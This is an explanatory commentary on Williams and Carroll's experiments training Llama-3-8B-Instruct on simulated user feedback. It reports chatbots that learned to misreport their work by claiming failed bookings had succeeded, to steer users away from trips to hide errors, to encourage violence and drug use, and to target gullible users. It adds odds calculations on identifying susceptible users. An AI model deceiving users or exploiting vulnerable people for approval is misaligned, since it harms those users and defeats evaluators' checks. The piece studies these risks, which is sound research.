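The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to be safe. In each round, the chatbot replied to simulated users, and a language model produced the users' feedback. KTO then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, and they approved if it supported them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.

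Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use. The booking chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Two safeguards worked only partly. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but more often steered users away from booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little change, so a developer who relied on them could have released a harmful chatbot.

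### How much depends on how the users were written

Williams and Carroll's experiment shows that a simple training method can find, by random trial, replies that encourage a user's harmful plan, even when the model starts with safety training that discourages such replies. The user's thumbs-up is not itself a finding, because the researchers designed the simulated user to reward that encouragement.

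The result about targeting also assumes that users' backgrounds give the chatbot a clear clue about whom it can exploit. In the experiment where only 2% of users were susceptible, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write each user's background. Susceptible users' backgrounds had to imply that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while everyone else's had to imply independence.

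Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while a good reply earns the opposite. The harmful reply then has the higher expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If 2% of users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest to favor the harmful reply. Backgrounds written for the purpose could easily contain a clue this strong, but a single remark by a real user probably wouldn't provide one.

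Several weak clues together could be enough to identify susceptible users. Four independent clues, each three times as common among susceptible users as among others, multiply the odds that a user is susceptible by 81. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation may well have that much information. Williams and Carroll also report that targeting still appeared when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility, so it doesn't depend on that clue. But the chatbot can only learn to target susceptible users if their text differs from other users' text, and it is unknown how much it differs in real conversations.

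The booking result depends much less on the users' personalities, because even sensible users may reward a false confirmation if they can't see the error. It does assume that users give feedback before discovering they have no ticket. A setting in which the chatbot advised users on risky decisions is less convincing, because users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then gave better ratings. Williams and Carroll themselves call this setup unrealistic.

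They argue that their results need only a small minority of real users to give feedback of this kind. That seems likely, since people may reward agreement, judge advice before its effects appear, or deliberately encourage bad behaviour. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human annotators' feedback taught models to persuade people that wrong answers were right. This supports the general mechanism, but not the targeting of vulnerable people.

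Simulation could reduce the remaining uncertainty without putting anyone at risk. Researchers could replace the invented backgrounds with anonymised histories from real users and vary how strongly the clues separate the two groups. If the calculation above is roughly right, targeting should disappear once the clues become too weak to outweigh the rarity of susceptible users. Researchers would still need real data to learn whether the clues in actual conversations are that weak.
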